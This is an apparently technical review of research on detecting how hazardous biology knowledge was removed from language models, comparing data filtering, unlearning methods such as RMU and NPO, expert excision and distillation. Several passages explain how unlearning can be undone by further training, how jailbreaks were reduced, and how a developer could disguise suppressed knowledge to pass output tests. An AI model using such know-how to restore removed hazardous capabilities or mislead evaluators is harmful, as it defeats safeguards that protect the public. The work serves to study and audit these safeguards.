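Multiple-choice tests may miss damage that appears when a model has to write an answer. Ko and colleagues looked for such damage by searching for knowledge holes, harmless questions that only the original model answers well. They tested a version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had unlearned with RMU, and another language model graded each answer from 1 to 10.

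They searched in two ways. To find holes in *adjacent* knowledge, they used their 1,000 keyword questions, of which 105 remained after filtering.

To find *latent* holes, in subjects with no obvious link to the forget set, Ko and colleagues trained a third model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A valid question scored the full 10 points if the unlearned model replied with gibberish, and fewer if the reply was merely poor. Invalid questions scored nothing. Additional rewards encouraged variety. They saved all 1,627 questions that scored 10 points, then removed unsuitable and repetitive ones, leaving 75.

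| Questions | Number | Average grade before | Average grade after | Share graded 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 105 | 7.8 | 4.5 | 45.7% |
| Latent | 75 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 98.7% |

The paper's headline figure, that up to 98.7% of test cases fail, is the last entry in the table and means that 74 of 75 questions received the lowest grade. Ko and colleagues had selected all 75 because the unlearned model had already failed them during the search. The figure therefore shows that the search finds real and repeatable failures, but it doesn't measure what share of harmless questions the model fails.

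The figure for adjacent questions is a better guide to how common the damage is, because the researchers wrote those questions without using the unlearned model's answers. The unlearned model completely failed 48 of the 105 (46%), and the original model failed none. The sample is small, so the margin of error is about 10 points, but even the lower end is a serious loss. The unlearned model's MMLU score had dropped by only about one point. The harmless questions it couldn't answer coherently included one about how virology relates to other sciences such as molecular biology and medicine.

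The latent holes may also have been close to biology. Ko and colleagues measured the variety of meanings in each set of questions, and for RMU the latent questions were no more varied than the adjacent ones. They suggest that the search stayed close to the forget set because RMU had done little harm elsewhere. If so, the result fits a loss of knowledge concentrated around the target.

They also tested three other methods on a different forget set, 50 harmful question-and-answer samples on subjects such as drugs and weapons. Between 32% and 75% of the answers to adjacent questions received the lowest grade. Those experiments also used a different base model, so they can't show whether RMU does less damage to adjacent knowledge than the other methods.

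Attempts to repair the holes show that the retain set's protection can be limited. Ko and colleagues further trained a model unlearned with one of these three methods, LLMU, on the questions it had failed. Its average grade on adjacent questions rose from 3.5 to more than 7. But the model also began giving harmful answers again, in 10% of cases after one form of training and 90% after another, and a second search found new holes.

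They then tried three rounds of adding known holes to the retain set and unlearning again from the beginning. In each round the model stopped giving harmful answers, but 87% to 95% of the latent questions found by a new search still received the lowest grade. Even on the 600 latent questions added to the retain set, the average grade rose only from 1.1 to 2.2. The searches again selected questions for failure, so the percentages don't measure how much damage remained.

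### Hazardous subjects that nobody targeted

Unlearning can also affect subjects that seem far from the forget set. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) made a model unlearn the answers to 100 of 200 harmful requests from a standard test set, then tested it on the other 100. The aim was to protect against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

*Perplexity* measures how poorly a model predicts a text. For harmful answers to the 100 requests left out of training, RMU raised the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 1.7 to about 34,000, about as high as for the requests used in training. Ordinary refusal training hardly changed it. RMU also reduced the share of the left-out requests that succeeded with hand-written jailbreaks from 68% to less than 1%. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern more weakly, with successful jailbreaks falling from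 74% to 15%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread of unlearning to how the model represents its answers. Activations for harmful answers formed a cluster separate from those for harmless ones, even when the harmful answers concerned different crimes. Harmful answers also share steps, such as using false documents, and opening phrases, such as "Here's a plan". Unlearning some of the answers in the cluster affected the rest.

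Harmless knowledge about the same subjects mostly survived. After unlearning with Zhang and colleagues' own method, Llama gave useful answers to 97 of 100 related harmless questions, and Mistral to 99. One of these questions was how a city's water supply works, which relates to a training request about contaminating it. Ko and colleagues found far more damage to adjacent knowledge, but with different methods and forget sets. Zhang and colleagues unlearned complete answers to harmful requests, whereas the biology forget set consists of scientific papers, in which most sentences are harmless.

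A model with high perplexity on a harmful answer may still hold the information and have only become unlikely to write in the style of a harmful answer. Either way, someone testing the model from outside can learn from which subjects are affected. Filtering out virology shouldn't remove the model's knowledge of burglary. If a model seems to have lost several kinds of hazardous knowledge with little in common except harm, but still knows the harmless facts around each of them, this suggests unlearning, unless the developer filtered each subject separately.

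### Does the curve depend on the method or the base model?

If each unlearning method left the same curve in every model, a tester could build a library of curves and look for a match. Rinberg and colleagues think something like this is possible. They compared four model families (Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B) and found almost the same loss near the target and the same rate of recovery with distance. They conclude that the curve is a property of the method.

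The evidence is stronger for ELM than for RMU. The paper describes both methods' curves as nearly identical in all four model families, but its list of experiments includes RMU only for Llama and Zephyr. It reports results for the other six methods only on Llama. All the models had 7 to 34 billion weights and had been trained to follow instructions.

Shah, Hu and Le (2025) also found, in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, that the method mattered more than the model. They made four models unlearn facts about Harry Potter and about US senators. Before unlearning, the models were more likely to recall facts about people and things with many connections to the rest of the topic, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51.

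One method, which trains a model to give generic answers, weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. The other, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's answers on other text, reversed it to between −0.14 and −0.25 in all eight combinations of topic and model. The facts were inside the target topic, so the result doesn't measure a ripple curve, but the sign of the correlation depended on the method in every model tested.

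Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six models with the same architecture, each with 254 million weights, on the same Wikipedia data. To vary how separate the models kept biology from other subjects, they let biology articles change only a small set of weights reserved for them during part of the training, and varied that part from none of the training to all of it. Biology became more separate as the share of this restricted training increased, according to three measures of the models' activations.

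Wybitul and colleagues then used three methods to unlearn biology in all six models and compared the damage at the same level of forgetting. The table shows how many times greater the damage was in the model with ordinary training than in the models that kept biology most separate.

| Method | Damage to distant subjects | Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | About 4 times |
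| RMU | About 4 times | No clear difference |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times, with overlapping errors | Same order of models, with overlapping errors |

Weighted gradient ascent most heavily penalises the predictions the model is most confident about. Weight divergence regularisation moves the weights as far as possible from their original values while continuing to train on the retain set. Neither these methods nor RMU used text from the three neighbouring subjects during unlearning, and all three methods damaged the model's knowledge of those subjects more than its knowledge of distant ones. This is further evidence that the damage decreases with distance from the removed topic.

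The fourfold difference for RMU applies only to distant subjects, where its damage was already very small. On the neighbouring subjects, the researchers found no consistent order among the models. They think the losses were too small to measure the difference, and do not conclude that there was none. The special training may also have changed the models in other ways, so separation might not be the only cause.

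The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Rinberg and colleagues compared models that several companies had trained by broadly conventional methods. These models may all mix biology with other subjects to a similar degree, in which case unlearning would damage them similarly. Wybitul and colleagues deliberately created a difference in structure that ordinary training may rarely produce. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has measured how separate biology is from other subjects in the four model families that RippleBench covers.

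The measurements also differ in sensitivity. If one model's loss on distant subjects rose by 0.004 and another's by 0.001, the first would have four times the damage, but a multiple-choice test would probably show no difference. Two ripple curves could therefore look the same even when the amount of damage differs.

Other work suggests that the effects of unlearning depend on more than the method or the model alone. *RepSelect* (2026) reports that automatic tuning of RMU's settings sometimes chose training steps so small that the method unlearned little, which the paper takes as a sign that RMU suits some models badly. Su and colleagues changed only the topic, keeping the model and method fixed, and the damage to other knowledge still varied enough for them to try to predict it from the text. RippleBench's curves all come from one forget topic, so they may not carry over to chemistry or cybersecurity.

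For a conventionally trained model that has lost dual-use biology, a curve measured on another such model is a reasonable guide to what ELM would do and a weaker guide to what RMU would do. It is a poor guide if the developer trained the model to keep biology separate, because unlearning could then leave neighbouring knowledge nearly intact. The boundary of the lost knowledge could be as sharp as one left by a precise filter.

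## What excision, refusal training and combined methods do

A developer can also let a model learn virology in one part of the network and then delete that part, or use two methods one after the other. Some of these approaches also remove neighbouring knowledge, and a tester could easily mistake that loss for the effect of a filter.

### Learning the topic in reserved weights

*Beyond Data Filtering* compared its two Wikipedia filters with a form of excision called selective gradient masking. The researchers reserved a small part of every layer for biology: one of the 32 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, and 64 of the 4,096 units that process each token separately. They then trained one model on all the articles, in three ways:

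- On biology articles, the model used all its weights to make predictions, but only the reserved weights changed.
- On a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them.
- On the remaining articles, they trained the model normally, and every weight could change.

At the end they set the reserved weights to zero.

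Articles outside the biology category still contain some biology. Once the reserved weights specialise in the subject, unlabelled biology text mostly changes those weights too. The researchers measured this effect by removing Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it.

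The table adds masking to the compute penalties given earlier for the two filters. A higher penalty means worse predictions.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Selective masking | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 99% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 38% | 67% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10% | 5% | −15% |

Masking removed more biology than either filter. It damaged neighbouring subjects more than the weak filter did, but less than the strict one. The weak filter and the masking used the same biology labels, so a broader definition of the topic can't explain the difference between 7% and 38%. If loss falls with compute at the illustrative rate used earlier (β = 0.1), masking raised the loss on biology about 12 times as much as the loss on its neighbours. The ratio is nearly 50 for the weak filter and about 3 for the strict one. A tester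 who saw only the curve might well conclude that the developer had filtered out biology and part of medicine.

The researchers' explanation is that the masked model learned less biology from the medical, chemical and environmental articles than the weakly filtered model did, but still learned other things from them. If so, some of the 38% would reflect successful removal. An average loss over whole articles can't separate biology from the other knowledge in them.

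This version of masking also resembles filtering more than the word "excision" suggests. The model's penalty on biology was already 85% before the deletion, because so few weights were free to learn the subject. With looser masking and more reserved weights, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after. When retrained, the main version took 350 steps to recover its biology, the same as the strictly filtered model, while a model unlearned with RMU took 50.

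### Moving knowledge into removable experts

Selective masking has to begin during pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. Each layer of these models contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

In every layer, the researchers found the eight experts that hazardous text used most, relative to general text. They added copies of these experts to the model and weakened the originals. In further training, hazardous text could change only the copies and the routers, and general text had to pass through the original experts. The researchers used extra penalties to train the routers to send hazardous text to the copies, then deleted the copies. Much of the hazardous knowledge remained elsewhere in the network, so they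 also applied a light round of RMU.

To find out what the deletion contributed, they applied the same round of RMU to the original model. These are the accuracies for one of their three models, Intern-S2, in per cent:

| Model | WMDP-Bio | Ten biology and health subjects in MMLU | All other MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.4 | 88.7 | 84.4 |
| RMU only | 33.3 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Excision, then RMU | 29.6 | 68.2 | 83.2 |

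RMU alone and excision followed by RMU both lowered scores on the target by at least 50 points. On the neighbouring subjects, RMU alone lowered scores by only 3 points, while excision followed by RMU lowered them by more than 20. The sharp hole left by RMU alone is what the starting hypothesis predicts for suppression. But the excised model shows the graded loss that the hypothesis predicts only for filtering, even though the original model had learned all of this biology. Jin and colleagues conclude that RMU alone suppressed answers to the benchmark and left adjacent knowledge in place, whereas excision removed that knowledge along with the target.

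The excised versions of the other two models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, lost 20 and 22 points on the same subjects. When the target was cybersecurity, the three excised models lost between 15 and 23 points on computer science. None of the six excised models lost more than 3 points on the other subjects. The ten biology and health subjects probably include virology and medical genetics, which overlap with the other target, so the loss of harmless knowledge may be somewhat smaller than the drops in the table.

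It is less clear that the deletion itself did the damage. Intern-S2's score on the full MMLU fell from 85.0% to 83.2% during the training that moved the knowledge, to 82.3% when the researchers deleted the copied experts, and to 81.0% after RMU. The deletion accounts for only about a quarter of the total drop. On WMDP-Bio, about 35 of the 54 points lost came from the final round of RMU. The published scores don't show how much each step harmed the neighbouring subjects.

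RMU can also do the same damage without any excision, so a 20-point loss in biology doesn't prove that excision took place. On Gemma 4, a separately tuned version of RMU reduced the score on the ten subjects from 81.5% to 60.4%, and excision followed by RMU reduced it to 59.8%. The retain loss weight was 4.45 for Gemma and 350 for Intern-S2, which may be why RMU preserved Gemma's neighbouring knowledge so poorly. The two weights aren't strictly comparable, because activations differ in size between models.

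Further training distinguished the effects of the deletion and RMU more clearly than the curve did. Jin and colleagues trained the excised Intern-S2 model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science subsets removed. Its WMDP-Bio score rose from 29.6% to 64.6%, almost exactly the 64.3% it had scored after the deletion and before RMU. Qwen3.5 recovered to 63.0%, compared with 62.9% before RMU. In both models, the training seems to have undone RMU and left the effect of the deletion in place. Gemma recovered only to 55.7%, well short of the 70.2% it had scored before RMU.

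### Why a deep deletion can look like heavy filtering

Excision and document filtering probably damage knowledge near the removed topic for a similar reason. A document filter discards the ordinary biology in a hazardous paper along with the hazardous material. When a developer trains such papers into removable experts, the ordinary biology goes into the experts too, and deleting them removes it.

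The routing figures fit this account. After the knowledge had moved, the copied experts received 65% to 76% of the routing weight on hazardous biology text and at most about 20% on general text. Nobody has measured the routing on questions about immunology or contract law. The share for immunology presumably falls between those figures, so the deletion would remove more of the computation used for an immunology question than for a contract law question.

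Filtering should leave most common facts intact, but excision can remove the part of the network that handles a fact, however many training documents contained it. Under the earlier rule that each tenfold change in document count changes the score by 10 points, a filter would have to discard about 99% of the documents on ordinary biology and health to cause a 20-point loss. A loss of that size in textbook biology would suggest either a very broad filter or damage to the network itself.

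### Counting refusals separately

Refusal training should leave knowledge of neighbouring topics intact. If a model trained this way seems to have lost some of that knowledge, it is probably over-refusing, which means declining harmless questions that resemble forbidden ones. O'Brien and colleagues describe the opposite case, a model that never refuses a request for a bomb recipe but can't help because it doesn't know one. A tester therefore has to record refusals and wrong answers separately.

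Suppose the reference model answers 800 of 1,000 adjacent questions correctly. The tested model refuses 150 of them and answers 680 of the other 850 correctly. If the tester marks refusals as errors, the tested model scores 68% and seems to have lost 12 points. Over-refusal is probably most common close to the target, so the accuracy curve would then slope gradually, like the one expected from a filter.

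The tested model scored 80% on the 850 questions it answered. The fair comparison is the reference model's score on the same 850, since the refused questions may have been unusually hard or easy. If the reference model answered 690 of those 850 correctly, the loss is only 1.2 points. Had the tested model also answered the 150 questions it refused, its overall score could have been anywhere from 68% to 83%.

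Rewording the refused questions may recover some answers. With an open-weight model, the tester can avoid most of the problem with refusals by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options, which requires no written reply. If a separate safety classifier blocks a question, the tester should count the block as a refusal too.

### Filtering followed by unlearning

A developer who has filtered the training data may still apply unlearning afterwards to deal with whatever the filter missed. O'Brien and colleagues did this with circuit breaking (RR among the eight methods tested on RippleBench), which turns the model's activations on hazardous text away from their original directions. A second version adds latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to bring out the unwanted knowledge and trains the model to resist.

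EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a page published with the models, gives these scores in per cent. "Filter" means the blocklist in both stages of pretraining.

| Removal | WMDP-Bio, robust | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 |
| Filter and circuit breaking | 25.0 | 26.1 | 39.5 |
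| Adversarial version | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 |
| Filter and adversarial version | 27.8 | 24.0 | 42.1 |

The filter alone lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and circuit breaking alone lowered it by 1.3, but together they lowered it by 5.5. With the adversarial version of circuit breaking, the separate losses were 1.7 and 2.2 and the combined loss was only 2.8, so the effects evidently don't add up in a fixed way. Some of the damage also had nothing to do with biology, because the model with the filter and ordinary circuit breaking lost nearly 8 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The MMLU totals don't measure how much of the remaining damage was in neighbouring subjects.

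When a model combines two removal methods, the larger drop in score can hide the smaller one. If filtering lowers the score on adjacent facts by 1 point and unlearning lowers it by 8, the tester will see a drop of roughly 9 points and have no reason to suspect filtering. Other tests can reveal both methods. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking often failed even then, which missing knowledge alone can't explain.

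Further training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking in the unfiltered model but did not restore hazardous knowledge in the filtered models. In a model with both filtering and circuit breaking, training on harmless text should therefore undo most of the circuit breaking but not restore the knowledge missing because of filtering. Such training similarly distinguished RMU from deletion in two of the models that Jin and colleagues tested.

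### Students of an unlearned teacher

Developers often make a cheaper model by *distillation*, in which a new model, the student, learns to imitate the predictions of an existing one, the teacher. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, started with an unlearned teacher and a student with random weights. At each point in a text, the student's training reduces

D = sum over possible next tokens w of p(w) × log[p(w) / q(w)]

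Here p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. D is zero when the two agree on every token. The training text can include the target topic, because the student learns the teacher's damaged predictions rather than the actual next words.

In one experiment, the researchers removed Korean from a small model that also knew English. In the other, they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. The student models also lacked the removed skill and relearned it much more slowly than their teachers. Some relearned it almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

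Such a student never learned the topic, yet it could have the same ripple curve as its teacher. If unlearning has left the teacher with poor predictions about oseltamivir, the student will learn to make the same poor predictions. This is an inference from the training objective, since Lee and colleagues did not measure knowledge at different distances from the target. The inference would be weaker if the developer also trained the student on the real text, which could teach it the facts the teacher had lost.

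Lee and colleagues' test on hazardous biology used a procedure that took less compute. They took an unlearned version of Gemma-2-2B, shrank all its weights by a quarter, and repaired the damage by distillation. The resulting model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. The repair used an amount of text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data, and they suspect they stopped it too early. Unfinished repair could lower scores in any subject, so the drop is weak evidence about inheritance.

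If students do inherit the curve, a tester could get conflicting results from one model. Its answers on neighbouring subjects would suggest unlearning, while its slow relearning would suggest filtering.

Lee and colleagues also produced the reverse case. They took a model that had learned the unwanted skill and trained it to imitate one that had never seen the relevant data, until the two gave almost identical predictions. When they trained both on that data, the imitator regained the skill much faster than the other model learned it. A tester could hardly have told the two apart by asking about neighbouring knowledge, because the imitator had been trained to match the other model's answers.

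## Deciding which method the evidence favours

A curve is evidence for a method only to the extent that other methods rarely produce the same curve. Both RMU and a precise token filter can leave a sharp hole. A blunt document filter, an unlearning method such as ELM, and excision can all cause a gradual loss. Before naming a method, the tester has to estimate how often each one produces the observed curve and how likely each one was before the test.

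### An illustration with invented probabilities

Bayes' theorem combines the two estimates:

P(method | curve) = P(method) × P(curve | method) / S

P(method) is the probability, before the test, that the method was used. P(curve | method) is the probability that the method leaves a curve like the one observed. S is the sum of P(method) × P(curve | method) over all methods considered.

Suppose the tester finds a sharp hole in the model's knowledge. For illustration, assume the probability of finding one is 0.4 under unlearning, 0.1 under document filtering and 0.3 under token filtering. The table shows how probable each method then is under different starting assumptions.

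| Starting assumptions | Unlearning | Document filtering | Token filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only unlearning and document filtering, equally likely | 80% | 20% | Not considered |
| All three, equally likely | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| Unlearning 50%, each filter 25% | 67% | 8% | 25% |
| Unlearning 20%, each filter 40% | 33% | 17% | 50% |

Every row uses the same curve. A tester who overlooks token filtering is 80% sure of unlearning, compared with 50% for one who considers it. Part of the drop occurs because adding a third method lowers the starting probability of unlearning from a half to a third. The next row keeps that starting probability at a half, and unlearning still reaches only 67%. The starting probabilities in the last row might suit a case where the developer has said publicly that it filters its training data.

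A gradual loss would be even weaker evidence. If every curve is either sharp or gradual, the probability of a gradual one is 0.6 under unlearning, and 0.9 and 0.7 under the other two methods. If all three methods were equally likely at the start, a gradual curve would lower the probability of unlearning only from 33% to 27%.

A real assessment would need more rows in the calculation for excision, distillation from an unlearned model, and the possibility that nobody removed anything.

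### A comparison that nobody seems to have run

A researcher could replace the invented probabilities with measured ones by giving filtered and unlearned versions of the same model the same questions, graded by distance from the removed topic. No published study appears to have done this. All eight altered Llama models that Rinberg and colleagues tested had undergone unlearning. *Beyond Data Filtering* has filtered models and an RMU model trained on the same Wikipedia articles, but its main results use the RMU model only to compare how fast the models relearn biology.

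*DETER* (2026) comes closer. It compares suppression during pretraining with RMU and gradient ascent applied to finished models, and it gives RMU as much medical text to forget as its own method used. It reports loss on medical articles and general web documents relative to a model trained without filtering, but these two kinds of text give only two points, too few to draw a curve.

One obstacle is the cost of training a model from scratch without a topic. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, wanted such a model because its ignorance would be certain, but they judged it too expensive and used questions about fictional authors instead. For biology, though, O'Brien and colleagues have already released filtered and circuit-broken models, and RippleBench is also public, so a researcher could run most of the missing comparison without training anything.

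### Features that discriminate better than shape

Some features of a model's failures should be much rarer under filtering than under unlearning, so finding one can shift the odds more than the curve does. Suppose a feature appears in half of all unlearned models and in 5% of filtered ones. In the example with three equally likely methods, finding it would raise the probability of unlearning from 50% to 91%, while not finding it would lower that probability only to 34%. If several features are independent, the tester can multiply their likelihood ratios, but two measurements of the same damage count only once.

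**Benchmark questions that fail while rewordings succeed.** A model trained on filtered data shouldn't know the missing facts in any wording, whereas unlearning sometimes suppresses only the wordings it trained against. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to small models from five families, made the models unlearn them by many methods, and measured how well the models predicted the facts in new wordings. Some methods changed the loss on particular sentences. These included gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to treat the forget set as examples of bad answers. Between 77% and 87% of the models from these methods still held the facts when the wording changed. Methods that edited the weights more directly removed the facts across wordings, but damaged other knowledge.

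To test for this, an expert can write several versions of each benchmark question. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) scores forgetting on direct, indirect and reversed questions. The reversed version of "Which enzyme does oseltamivir block?" is "Which drug blocks neuraminidase?" Some versions will be harder for any model, so the tester should measure how far the score drops from the reference model's on each version. Questions about other facts on the same topic are not a substitute, and using them was one of the weaknesses of the comparison between WMDP-Bio and RippleBench.

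Filtering biology out of Wikipedia did not harm knowledge of distant subjects, whereas TAR and GradDiff lowered scores at every distance. A loss on distant topics therefore counts against filtering if the reference model is closely related to the tested one, such as the same model before its final training. If the reference is another company's model, the loss may only mean that the tested model is weaker overall. Intact distant knowledge does not distinguish filtering from RR or PB&J, which also left it almost unharmed.

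**Losses that follow documents and not meaning.** The tester can extend the earlier contrast between the ferret fact and the tobacco mosaic virus to a few hundred facts and fit

loss = a + b × (share of documents lost) + c × (similarity to the topic)

A large b with c near zero would favour filtering, but not conclusively. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a gradient-based unlearning method may also suppress two things together just because they often appear in the same training text.

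A keyword blocklist should leave a more specific trace. O'Brien and colleagues' list includes "pathogen", so it would probably discard many news stories about food recalls for bacteria but few about recalls for broken glass. The tester can choose stories of both kinds that an embedding model places at similar distances from virology, then ask the language model about them. If it answers correctly only about the glass recalls, a blocklist is a good explanation.

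The tester should ask the same questions with and without technical terms in the prompt. A filtered model lacks the fact either way, but some unlearned models fail because of the words in the prompt. The experiment that inserted "SARS-CoV-2" as a wrong option showed this.

**Incoherent answers.** Ko and colleagues found that RMU can leave a model incoherent near the topic. A filtered model has learned to write normally but lacks the facts, so it tends to give a fluent wrong answer, as the token-filtered model did on botulism.

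The tester can collect written answers to questions at each distance from the topic and have someone grade their coherence without knowing which model wrote them. If answers become incoherent only near the topic, unlearning is the better explanation. Fluent wrong answers are weaker evidence for filtering, because a model unlearned with ELM may also produce them, and later fine-tuning may make an unlearned model's answers fluent again.

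Nobody has measured how often any of these features appears in filtered models, so their strength is still a matter of judgement.

### Innocent causes of the same curves

A model can show a hole or a gradual loss although nobody removed anything.

The topic may be rare in any collection of text. Under the earlier rule of 10 points for each tenfold change in the number of documents, a fact found in 400 documents would score 27 points below one found in 200,000. Comparison with a good reference model cancels most of this effect. If the only reference is a rough peer, the tester should also test a harmless subject that is equally rare in public text, such as the classification of lichens. A model that trails its peers by as much on lichens as on virology is probably weak on rare facts in general.

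A training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, can also produce a local gap. Research on avian influenza moves quickly, so questions near that topic are more likely to depend on recent papers than questions about cell membranes. The tester should look up when each fact first appeared and keep only those that predate the earlier of the two models' cutoffs by a year or two, since new findings take time to spread to many documents. If the loss disappears among the older facts, the cutoff explains it.

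Small models learn common facts and miss specialised ones, so their knowledge thins towards any advanced subject. Comparison with a model that has a similar number of weights and a similar amount of training text controls for this, though the training text is often secret. A second curve around an advanced subject that nobody would want to remove, such as particle physics, also helps. The slope should be similar around both subjects if the model is just small, but should appear only around virology if virology was removed.

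The loss of adjacent facts can be hard to detect because a model may infer them from what it has learned elsewhere. Rinberg and colleagues cite an observation by Barez and others that models can reconstruct a removed capability from pieces of harmless knowledge. A filtered model trained without any text about oseltamivir might still work out what a neuraminidase blocker would do to a virus, if it has learned what the enzyme does. Facts next to the topic would then seem intact, and a broad document filter could look like a precise method. To control for this, the tester can include facts that reasoning can't supply, such as the year a drug was first approved. The tester can also compare immediate answers with answers given after step-by-step reasoning. If the model gives the adjacent facts correctly only after reasoning, it is probably deriving them.

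The format of the exam is another possible cause. The control, which O'Brien and colleagues used, is to give both models the same practice on multiple-choice text after filtering out any hazardous biology.

Chance affects results most when the tester examines single facts. Yang and Yeung repeatedly retrained models that had never seen their invented facts. In nine cases out of ten, the loss on a fact shifted by up to 0.93 nats from one retraining to the next, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. A few surprising failures are therefore not evidence that the topic was removed.

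### Classifiers that recognise unlearned models

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to tell whether an answer came from an original model or a version unlearned with RMU or NPO, using both versions' answers to the same questions. They report accuracy above 90% even on questions unrelated to the removed knowledge, and better detection in larger models.

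The 90% figure depends on what the tester can see. From the activations just before the output, accuracy for RMU was generally above 90%. From text alone, it varied widely. These are the accuracies for RMU, in per cent, where guessing would give 50:

| Model | Answers to MMLU questions | Answers in general conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 54 | Not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79 | 68 |
| Yi-34B | 96 | 87 |

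NPO was much easier to detect. On Zephyr-7B, the classifier recognised it from text 99% to 100% of the time, because NPO had degraded the model's answers in general.

The classifier's accuracy also depended on its training examples. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* used equal numbers of WMDP and MMLU questions. The Llama classifier, when trained on WMDP answers alone, scored only 52% on MMLU and 55% on conversation. A classifier trained on Llama also worked poorly on other models, although those trained on the other three transferred better. An outsider who lacks the original version of a suspect model would have to rely on a classifier trained on other models.

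The larger problem for inferring how a topic was removed is that the classifier had only two labels, original and unlearned, and none for filtered models. It might label a filtered model as original because nothing disturbed the model's activations, or as unlearned because the model answers biology questions badly. Adding filtered models as a third class would settle this, and O'Brien and colleagues' public models would be a good place to start.

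Such a classifier can produce many false positives even when it is used only to detect unlearning. If 10 out of 100 suspect models are unlearned, and the classifier correctly labels 90% of both the unlearned models and the others, it will correctly flag 9 models and wrongly flag 9. A flagged model then has only a 50% chance of being unlearned.

In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues address the different question of which items a developer deliberately made a model forget. They try to infer this even if nobody can retrieve those items any more. This could help a tester find the edge of the target topic, once there is other reason to believe the model was unlearned.

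### Unlearned models against never-taught ones

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) used a comparison closer to the one a tester needs. Kaleem invented 156 people and assigned each a birth city from a list of 12. Kaleem fine-tuned two small models, with 124 million and 596 million weights, on the cities of 108 of these people, then made the models unlearn the cities of 48 of those people. The comparison models started from the same point but learned only the other 60 people's cities.

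In some of the unlearned models, Kaleem froze the lower layers during unlearning, so the facts were certainly still there. These models answered correctly about as rarely as the never-taught ones. Kaleem measured the difference with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen fact scores higher in one model than a randomly chosen fact does in the other. A value of 0.5 means that the score can't separate the two models. For accuracy, AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, whether or not the questions were reworded. Wrong answers about the target topic are therefore almost no evidence of which method was used, and rewording the questions won't always reveal that a model was unlearned.

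The probability of the correct answer separated the models much better, with AUROC values between 0.10 and 0.17 for every unlearned model in the comparison. The never-taught version of the smaller model gave the true city an average log-probability of −9 nats, while two versions unlearned with NPO gave it −33 and −36. Kaleem could apply RMU successfully only to the larger model, where it left the true city 8 nats below the never-taught level, or about 3,000 times less probable. There is no reason for a model that was never taught about a person to rank the true city below the others, but unlearning can lower that city's probability too far.

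Some of this drop was general damage, because NPO also lowered the log-probability of the true city by 10 to 17 nats for people whom no model had learned about. A tester should therefore subtract the drop on unrelated facts that the model never learned, as Kaleem did. The remaining drop was clear in every case.

Kaleem cites a gap of 2.82 nats in Yang and Yeung's study as the same effect, but that gap is in the opposite direction, because their models predicted reworded facts better than a never-taught model would. Yang and Yeung also found that gradient ascent and NPO often overshot the never-taught level, which does support Kaleem.

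It is unclear how well the result carries over to filtered pretraining. To make the never-taught models, Kaleem left 48 isolated facts out of a short fine-tuning run, whereas a filtered model is trained without most of a subject from the beginning. Knowledge from fine-tuning may also be easier to suppress than knowledge from pretraining. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that unlearning removed pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge in models that process both images and text.

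An outsider rarely has a never-taught model to compare with, but can look for a cruder version of the same sign, a score below chance. On four-option questions whose correct answers are spread evenly across the letters and whose options give no clues, a model that never learned the answers should score about 25%. A score clearly below that would suggest that something made the model less likely to choose the right answers. Unlearned models often won't show this sign, because their published scores mostly lie at or slightly above 25%.

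A developer could also disguise the result. Yang and Yeung lowered the scores of the forgotten answers by a fixed amount and left the knowledge in place. This passed all their output-based tests in 12 of 45 cases.

### Relearning speed and internal readings

Access to the weights adds two kinds of evidence. One is how quickly a model relearns the topic. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, the model unlearned with RMU relearned biology in 50 steps, while the strictly filtered model took 350 and the weakly filtered one took 325. A stronger version of this test is to train the model on half of the missing facts and then test it on the other half. Kaleem found that unlearned models improved more on the untrained half than never-taught models did. Distillation can make an unlearned model relearn slowly, so fast relearning is better evidence of suppression than slow relearning is of filtering.

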